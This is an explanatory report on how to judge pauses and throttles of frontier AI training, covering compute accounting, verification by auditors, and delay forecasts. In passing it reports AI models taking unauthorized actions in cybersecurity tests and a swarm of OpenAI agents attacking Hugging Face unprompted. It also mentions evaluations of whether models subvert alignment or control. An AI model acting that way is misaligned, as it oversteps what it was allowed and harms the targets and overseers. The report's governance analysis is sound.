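# Evaluating pauses and throttling of frontier AI training runs

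## What pausing or throttling AI training means

A pause temporarily stops a defined set of AI training activities. A throttle slows them, for instance by capping the share of computing power that a company may devote to research. Curtailment covers both. Most proposals target the frontier, the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date, and so the few companies working near it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Supporters want time to test models, learn how to control them and write rules for them. Opponents doubt that a curtailment would provide much time, or fear that less careful developers would use it to catch up.

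For several years, pausing training was only a proposal. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training after their models took unauthorized actions in cybersecurity tests, although Fortune (2026) reported that both were also said to be working on more powerful models. A company can evidently pause some training while it continues to develop stronger models. Whether a pause delays any capability depends on what was stopped, and judging that requires some knowledge of how these companies build a model.

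### How developers build a frontier model

Development starts with pretraining. The developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through a large neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) more accurately. Researchers score the result by perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the i-th token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among eight equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that pretraining can take months and occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

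Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces answers or attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Human reviewers did the scoring in the version Amodei described, but software can often check answers in mathematics and programming. The developer then tests the model, usually with some outside help, and may release it. After release, part of the company's computing power goes to running the model for customers, which engineers call inference.

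Companies also run smaller experiments to test new designs, data mixtures and training methods before committing a large cluster to one run for months. Training runs and experiments together make up a company's R&D compute, which is separate from the compute that serves customers. The same chips can do most of these jobs, so a company that stops one kind of work has a strong incentive to use the chips for another.

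AI progress comes from compute, algorithms, data and researchers. More compute allows a larger network, more training data or more reinforcement learning. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a method that halves the requirement is worth about as much to a developer as twice the chips. Data can run short, though developers now produce some of it with their own models. Researchers choose which experiments to run on the available chips, and AI systems have begun to take over parts of their work. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, this would be called recursive self-improvement. The think tank IFP found evidence that companies are automating more and more of their research, but only limited evidence on whether this has sped up progress in AI capabilities in general.

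Removing compute also slows algorithmic progress, because researchers find better algorithms largely through experiments, which use compute. If a restriction covers only the largest runs, companies can continue these experiments and use what they learned as soon as the restriction ends.

### Forms of curtailment

A full halt stops pretraining, reinforcement learning and research experiments, so R&D compute falls to zero and only the serving of existing models continues. It is the most expensive form of pause to carry out, though the simplest to describe.

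A cap on the size of a run forbids training above a set amount of compute, but algorithmic progress weakens it over time. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After two years, a run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one from a run four times as large using the old methods, although nobody had broken the rule. A limit on capability itself avoids this problem. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers such limits to compute caps. Under his proposal, regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He has not proposed values for these thresholds. However, capability is harder to measure than compute, because a developer knows in advance how much compute a run will use but not exactly how capable the resulting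 model will be.

A limit on the share of compute used for R&D moves chips to other work instead of leaving them idle. If a company agrees to cut that share from 60% to 30%, its R&D compute halves on the day of the change. If its total stock of chips then doubles over the following year, its R&D compute returns to the original level, but is still lower than it would have been without the limit.

Another kind of throttle delays the use of new models in AI research. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using newly trained models that advance its capabilities to help develop more powerful successors. Amodei proposed a legally required wait, initially 60 to 90 days, that a qualified agency could extend. Diario TI notes that safety work would be exempt. Training can continue during the wait, but researchers use the older model for longer, so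 the progress lost is the difference between what the two models would have contributed in that time. That loss may be very small while people do most of the research and grow large once AI does most of it.

Delaying a release restricts who may use a finished model but leaves the company free to train the next one, so it is not a training pause. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service for several weeks in 2026, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. A company may even use a withheld model to speed up its training of other models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reports a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished training its large Claude 3.5 Opus model in 2024, kept it in-house and used it to generate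 training data and reward signals for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The claim is contested, since Bloomberg had reported that Opus was behind schedule.

One announcement can combine several of these forms. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, a news agency report on Anthropic's statement of November 30, 2026, lists a postponement of the next model's training from November to January, a postponed general release for some advanced models, limits on the internal use of one model during testing, and the 14-day wait. Smaller research projects continued. Only the postponed training is a pause. The postponed releases are neither a pause nor a throttle. The 14-day wait is a throttle, and the limits on internal use may act as one if researchers would otherwise have worked with that model.

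### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The best-known early proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 22, 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. They proposed a temporary limit on capability, with research below that limit free to continue, and expressly did not ask for a pause on AI development in general.

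No major developer complied. The Guardian (2023) reported six months later that the letter had gathered more than 30,000 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, said that executives had kept going because they were in a "race to the bottom", and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. Critics also objected that a company may need more than six months of preparatory work before its next large run, in which case it could have obeyed the letter in full without losing anything.

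By July 2026, concern had shifted to the automation of AI research. Over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which they said the world lacks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a call for a framework capable of throttling AI development, while The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter asks for neither a stop nor a pause. These descriptions are compatible, since the signatories wanted the means to slow development but left open when to use them.

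They also did not say what pacing would consist of. IFP called the term vague and proposed a conditional version that would specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and encourage a company that passes the threshold to shift compute and staff from those activities to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. AI capabilities might still improve much faster under this scheme than they do today. An evaluator who compared progress before and after might then conclude that the policy had failed, even though progress could have been faster without it.

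*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September by the CEO of Anthropic, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Pacing, as he defines it, does not mean halting training. He had seen little sense in the 2023 proposal because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the time gained. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed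 to pace the frontier. Musk also endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which would be a delayed release.

The proposals became more specific in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would not cross until their ability to monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he specified neither the first limit nor its date. His example of a milestone was a successor to the present tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist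 Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), but he did not settle how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. Perplexity is useful because it can be measured directly from pretraining, but it is a less obvious guide to what a model can do after reinforcement learning, or to whether its behavior is safe.

Eight days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include the 60-to-90-day lag and the capability thresholds, but called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Others want stricter limits. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. According to Axios' *First look*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed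 an internationally verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

### What an evaluator has to find out

Measures this different need common terms of assessment. Let T₀(c) be the date on which capability level c would have arrived without the curtailment, and T₁(c) the date on which it does arrive. The delay at that level is

D(c) = T₁(c) − T₀(c)

T₀ lies on the counterfactual path, the course capability would have taken without a pause or throttling. Because nobody can observe this path directly, an evaluator has to estimate T₀ and then answer questions about scale, persistence, reversibility and measurability.

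**Scale** is the size of the delay, and it has no meaning until one says whose delay it is. A company that pauses sets back its own frontier, meaning its own best model. The frontier of the whole industry moves only as far as rivals allow. If the pausing company leads its nearest rival by a time g, loses a time d, and the rival carries on exactly as before, then

frontier delay = min(d, g)

If a company with a two-week lead pauses for six weeks, it delays the frontier by two weeks. If its lead is three months, the same pause delays the frontier by the full six weeks, and if it was already behind, the pause doesn't delay the frontier at all. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, with Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind. That is a good argument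 that the postponement hurts Anthropic's competitive position, but it doesn't establish that the frontier will be delayed by six weeks.

A pause may change how rivals behave. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes on his own behalf, distinguishes individual from collective restraint, and notes that an actor who slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead allows without falling behind. But he disputes the common picture of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to race whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk by ten points if the competitor also rushes, but raises it by 40 if the competitor waits, so each side may prefer to wait as long as it expects the other to wait.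 The numbers are invented, but they show why rivals' reactions matter. The formula leaves these out, so it understates the effect of a pause that others copy and overstates the effect of one that spurs them on.

**Persistence** is the share of the delay that remains at later capability levels. If a company loses six weeks at one level and is still six weeks behind its counterfactual path a year later, persistence is 1. If faster progress after the pause has shrunk the gap to three weeks, persistence is 0.5, and rebound has erased the other half of the delay. One possible cause of rebound is overhang, the unused capacity that builds up during a curtailment.

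**Reversibility** is the degree to which the people in charge can undo the curtailment and its side effects. Restarting a run from saved weights is easy, but winning back customers, departed staff or a lost lead may not be. Reversibility is independent of persistence. Lifting a pause ends the restriction but does not make up the weeks already lost, so even a fully reversible pause can leave a permanent delay.

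**Measurability** is whether the available data could show the effect if it were there. It depends on the minimum detectable delay, the smallest delay that a given measure and study design could reliably distinguish from noise. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new and steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research organization Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Measures that disagree about whether the whole trend has changed are unlikely to reveal a delay of a few weeks at one company.

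Anthropic's postponement of a training run is easy to reverse, but its effect is hard to measure. The company can start the run when it chooses, and Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments, with no permanent commitment. The more than 100 employees whom Anthropic is moving to safety projects could return to their old work, although they would not recover the time spent away from it. The effect is hard to measure because the finished model was always going to appear months after training started, on a date that outsiders did not know, and timetables for large models slip for ordinary reasons. An embedded evaluator could confirm from internal records that pretraining began six weeks late, but nobody could tell from a benchmark score for the finished model whether its capabilities arrived six weeks late, two weeks late or on time.

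## Establishing how much training was curtailed

From a company's announcement, an evaluator can learn which activity has stopped and perhaps for how long. To judge the size of the pause, the evaluator also needs to know how much computing power that activity was using and what the chips did afterwards. The compute taken away from the activity is

gross curtailment = C × r × a × f × t

where C is the company's total compute, r the share it spends on R&D, a the share of R&D compute that the halted activity would have used, f the fraction of the activity that stopped, and t the length of the pause. Epoch AI counts compute in H100 equivalents (H100e), one of which is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip. With t in months, the formula gives an answer in H100e-months.

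Outsiders can estimate C and r for at least one company. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and divided its compute that year roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers. It is harder to find out how a company divides its R&D compute among activities. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the runs that produced released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A pause confined to final training runs would therefore not have affected about nine-tenths of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024.

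### Halting reinforcement learning for a month

A hypothetical developer has 1,000,000 H100e and spends half of its compute on R&D, with an assumed 30% of that half going to reinforcement learning. It halts all reinforcement learning for a month and continues everything else. The gross curtailment is 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 150,000 H100e-months, which is 30% of the month's R&D compute, or 2.5% of a year's if the developer's stock of chips stays the same size. The result is proportional to the assumed 30%, so if reinforcement learning used 10% of R&D compute, the halt would remove 50,000 H100e-months.

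The effect of the halt depends on where the freed chips go:

| Use of the freed chips | R&D compute during the month (H100e) | Capability work removed (H100e-months) |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, or idle | 350,000 | 150,000 |
| Safety research | 500,000 | 120,000 |
| Half to customers, half to other capability experiments | 425,000 | 75,000 |
| Other capability experiments | 500,000 | 0 |

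The row for safety research assumes, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* does, that safety research advances capabilities as much as direct capability research would with one-fifth of the compute. An evaluator who looked only at total R&D compute could not tell whether a company had moved its chips to safety research or to experiments for its next model. The zero in the last row means that the company did as much capability work as before, but of a different kind. The halt may still delay the company's current model while it works out better methods for the next one.

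Chips taken off research could realistically go to serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that demand for its models consistently exceeded its available compute. A company with more demand than it can serve can earn money from those chips. But it also has strong reasons to keep its researchers busy, and a promise only to stop reinforcement learning would not prevent it from giving them the chips.

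An evaluator should compare the developer's R&D compute during the month with what it had planned to use, because its stock of chips keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, or about 12% growth a month. If the developer in the example grew at that rate, it would gain around 120,000 H100e during the pause. If it also switched all its reinforcement-learning chips to serving customers but put every new chip into research, its R&D compute would end the month only about 6% lower than it began. An evaluator who compared those two dates would miss most of the curtailment. The best baseline is an allocation plan that the developer wrote before it decided to pause.

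The measured size of a cut also depends on the unit. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model to produce attempts, and Denain and Wu assume that it uses a smaller fraction of a chip's peak speed than pretraining. If so, chips that move from reinforcement learning to pretraining would perform more operations than they did before the pause, even though the number of chips and their cost stayed the same. An evaluator should say whether a figure counts chips, dollars or operations, and compare only figures in the same unit.

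### Four options for slowing US companies

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four ways the US government could slow the country's AI companies. It would start with the simplest and move towards those that are harder to run, choosing either minimum shares of compute for particular uses or a time lag on the models used in research. The four differ greatly in how much training they would curtail and in the evidence needed to establish that amount.

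The simplest option is a temporary **pause with all compute serving customers**. Companies could not improve their frontier models, including those they keep in-house, and any chips that customers did not need would stand idle. The developer in the example would lose all 500,000 H100e of its R&D compute during the pause. An auditor would have to confirm that the work was for outside customers and that the company used none of it as training data. To prevent that reuse, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data. Staff could still make existing models cheaper to run, and a company that expected the pause could generate training data in advance. Because no training would be allowed, any large training run would be a clear violation.

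A less drastic rule sets **floors on the use of compute**, for instance at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. That leaves 5% for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would yield capability gains worth another 5%, for an effective total of 10%. If the developer in the example had been spending its whole R&D half on capability work, the floors would effectively cut that work by 80%. An auditor needs a complete inventory of the company's compute, evidence of what each part is used for, and a way to check the publications against the safety workloads. The government would also need scores for unreleased models, because the plan is to adjust the floors in response to measured capability.

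Whether a company meets a percentage floor also depends on which chips are counted. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. Anthropic has paid for such compute, while OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including Microsoft's share might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 of them to serve customers. If a regulator also counts 25 units on a partner's platform, the share serving customers rises from 50% to 60% (75 of 125 units). This brings the company closer to a floor of 70% without it moving any chips.

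Under the **nine-month lag**, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Like Anthropic's much shorter 14-day wait, the lag removes no R&D compute and lets every kind of training continue, so the quantity to record is the work that newer models would have done. An auditor must know when each model finished training, which may be unclear if the company keeps updating it, and must decide from a model's activity whether it was conducting or assisting AI research. Much of the company's ordinary work could count as assisted research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that research there advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety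 research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit.

Finally, a **monthly risk limit** would cap the danger that a company creates and let it decide how to stay under the cap. The proposal's example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, estimated by several independent assessors with employee-level access. They would have to examine nearly everything, including the next training run, what happens if it produces a more capable model than expected, how models are monitored inside the company, and who can authorize withdrawing one. Capability research could continue wherever the assessors were satisfied that it was safe, so the limit could curtail all training or none, and the rule alone wouldn't show how much. Compliance would also be a matter of judgment, so an honest mistake or a biased assessment would be much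 harder to prove than a breach of a compute floor. The AI Futures Project points out that an existing risk report by METR contains no numerical risk estimates, which this system would require.

### Safety research and capability research

The floors depend on separating safety research from capabilities research, which is difficult because the same experiment can serve both purposes. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, and will certainly make it more useful to customers and to the company's own engineers. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. The company also knows far more than a regulator about what an experiment is for, and has an interest in describing it as safety work.

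Compulsory publication is meant to spare the regulator that judgment. A company that has to publish whatever it does with its safety compute can still use that compute for capability research, but it pays for all of it and shares the benefit with its competitors. This removes most of the incentive to cheat, and others can easily notice serious violations. An auditor would mainly have to check whether the company had published the work.

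Publication also discourages companies from using their best models and production code in safety experiments, because rivals can read the results. Safety research on outdated systems may be less relevant. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that auditors approve some exceptions beforehand, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could request more redactions, and auditors with access to the full records would make sure that capability advances were still published. The floor would begin at around 5%, low enough that the public would lose little if companies wasted all of it on capabilities, and would rise to 25% once the system worked. Alternatively, auditors could let the research stay private and estimate how much each company would gain by using the results in its frontier models.

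A company that publishes its capability research gives up a private advantage, but the research still happens and rivals can build on it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended keeping the causes of the company's recent speed-up secret partly because disclosure "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". He was not talking about safety research and has a commercial reason to prefer secrecy, but his point applies to any published work that improves capabilities. An evaluator should count such work as capability research even when the company has met every requirement to publish it.

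### Checking the figures

Chip counts are the easiest evidence to collect without a company's cooperation. Epoch AI infers them from the electrical power of data centers, company spending and the types of chip in use. Its 90% interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e (28% below the central estimate to 25% above it). The month-long halt in the example affects 15% of the developer's compute, which would be too small a change to detect with that uncertainty even if the company had switched the chips off. If the company used them for other work instead, the count would not change. Chip counts are still useful for estimating the total in a percentage rule, and they could show that a company has much more capacity than it declared.

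Company accounts give more detail on how a firm divides its compute, but only in broad categories. Tom's Hardware calculated from Anthropic's filing that serving customers took at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. In the example, moving the reinforcement-learning chips to customers would shift 2.5% of a half-year's compute from one line of the accounts to another. Anthropic's serving costs more than doubled in a year, so a change of that size would be hard to notice. The accounts would not show a transfer to other experiments at all, nor would they show idle chips, since some of Anthropic's contracts require a minimum payment regardless of use.

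Internal records are much more detailed. An evaluator could answer most questions about a one-month halt by comparing the original plan with a log of which job ran on which chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalog of 28 methods, includes a duty to keep such records and show them to inspectors on request. Scher considers this easier to introduce than permanent auditors, but weaker as evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors access to facility records, and large companies keep logs of computing jobs anyway. Ensuring that the log is complete remains an unsolved problem. Scher also suggests that several employees from different divisions sign regular statements of compliance. This would be inexpensive, though he doubts that it would stop a highly competent violator.

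Employees who know that a log is false could report it. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify how a company allocates its compute, if the government imposes harsh penalties. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a good precedent. It pays informants 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Employees of AI companies had less support in late 2026. That October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, two of the three believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former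 colleagues were afraid to speak. Such fear would make whistleblowing a poor safeguard on its own, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Embedded auditors are the most promising way to check a pause at a cooperative company because they can read the records and question the staff. The US nuclear regulator has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. AI companies began something similar only in autumn 2026. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says compute and training information is commercially sensitive, and gives this as one reason for showing evaluators evidence that the company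 cannot publish.

The closest thing to a trial of compute auditing was a separate METR assessment, carried out at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. METR saw data on training and compute and results from unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had up to October 2025, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. An outside team with this kind of access can therefore learn a good deal about a company's compute. However, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot easily check the report's conclusions. METR was estimating the speed of progress, and certifying that a particular activity had stopped would be a different and probably easier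 job.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. It signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, under which six evaluators will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Their access is limited to that purpose, and none of the pilot's four areas concerns the use of compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. All of these schemes are voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what evaluators may see and publish. Some evaluators also have other interests. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic chose as an embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according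 to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Hardware monitoring would reduce the need to trust either the company or the auditor. Software could use a chip's power draw and memory use to judge whether it is training a model or running one. Cloud providers already use comparable tools to detect unauthorized cryptocurrency mining. But the method is least suited to rules that allow some research and forbid the rest, since permitted and forbidden experiments may produce similar readings. It would probably also work poorly for the halt in the example, because much of reinforcement learning consists of running a model, as serving customers does. Scher judges that checks on chip use still need significant research and development, whereas whistleblower channels, interviews and signed statements would be straightforward to set up. The AI Futures Project expects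 embedded auditors and government enforcement to be enough for rules within the United States, and sees hardware monitoring mainly as preparation for agreements between countries.

Any such system covers only the chips inspectors know about. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips for around half of the algorithmic innovations used in the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Inspectors could confirm a pause on every large cluster and still miss research on that scale. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a company would eventually need larger, more visible runs to find out which of its discoveries were worth using.

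## Predicting the delay from the compute removed

An evaluator who knows how much compute a curtailment removed can use a model of AI progress to predict the delay. It is best to make the prediction before any results come in, because someone who has seen the outcome can usually find a model that fits it.

The simplest calculation concerns a single training run. Suppose a developer trains its next model with compute C₁ instead of the planned C₀. Researchers multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. If compute normally grows at a rate g_C and efficiency at a rate g_A, the developer falls behind its planned path by

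delay = ln(C₀/C₁) / (g_C + g_A)

Compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Halving the run's compute then causes a delay of ln 2 / ln 12 = 0.28 years, or just over three months. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at their usual pace. If the curtailment also stops experiments, algorithms will improve more slowly and the delay will be longer.

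### When compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that includes both effects. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a given reliability. Their first equation makes the horizon Y depend on effective compute, where C is now training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency:

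Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how experiments improve algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, and λ is how strongly progress responds to it. A higher β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at the point where A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which gives

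g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Next, let k be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at the rate k × (g_C + g_A). If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, this becomes

g_Y = k × (1 + λ/β) × g

Whitfill and colleagues infer that k is constant because both time horizons and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The factor multiplying g is then constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. With their values of about 0.454 for k and 0.95 for λ/β, a 10% increase in R&D compute lengthens the horizon by about 9%.

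The delay is greater for models that can handle longer tasks. Time horizons doubled about every seven months in the period studied. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months, so a model that can handle tasks twice as long arrives seven months late, and one that can handle tasks eight times as long arrives 21 months late. If compute growth returns to normal after a year but the lost compute isn't made up, the delay stops increasing at six months.

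To test whether k is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms, so they used the several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and also measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope explained most of the variation within the groups (R² of 0.906 across 30 data points). The R² rose to 0.949 after they corrected for some models having too much or too little training data for their size. The horizon still leveled off slightly at the top of the range, and they do not consider the test decisive because it included only two model families.

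They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the leveling off is real, the delays are longer. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay grows from two years to seven.

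These forecasts cover years of slower compute growth and cannot be scaled down to a short stop. A one-month halt leaves the developer's stock of chips growing as before, so the equation predicts the same long-run growth and does not estimate the work lost during the month. In the model, algorithms also adjust instantly to a change in compute, which is a reasonable simplification for a forecast to 2033 but not for a pause of a few weeks.

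The researchers also assume that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. When they added human staff as an input, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not add AI systems that do research, and they explicitly exclude the possibility that such systems could drive rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips.

### How much compute an innovation needs

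If researchers can find better algorithms with little compute, removing compute will cause less delay than this model predicts. The finding about eight H100 chips that Scher cites comes from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, the first empirical study of the question. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he totaled the operations used to train every model in the original publication and recorded the capacity of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under a cap.

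A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would the limit of eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed about 50 H100s' worth of capacity. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

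The catalogue includes only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. It also omits reinforcement learning and may miss discoveries by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that never reached an open model. These gaps make it look as though innovation needed less compute than it did. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully. Among innovations that needed a meaningful number of operations, the number required grew about 2.5-fold a year. On this trend, the median innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, so a cap that would have had little effect in the past could slow research considerably.

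The catalogue also gives every innovation the same weight, which is a more serious problem for predicting delay. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that a few innovations account for most of the gains and that those gains depend on scale. They removed improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and their savings were about the same at every scale tested.

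The savings from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the factor rose to 352. Better rules for balancing model size against training data contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the total gain the researchers reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

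The transformer is also in Barnett's catalogue. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips much weaker than H100s. A strict cap would have allowed them to invent it but would have hidden most of its value. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute make such innovations harder to identify and less useful.

The evidence for dependence on scale also has weaknesses. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by modern standards, so the factor of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reached the compatible conclusion that the most valuable advances needed large scale, although innovations that did not need it were worth up to a 3.5-fold increase in compute. I would therefore be wary of reading Barnett's half as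 half of all progress.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress also disagree. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a gain of roughly 20,000-fold over nine years, or threefold a year, and attributed about a fifth of it to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year, and attributed almost three-quarters of it to the transformer. Whitfill and colleagues derived 3.5-fold a year from time horizons, but their 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a review of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of threefold to 60-fold.

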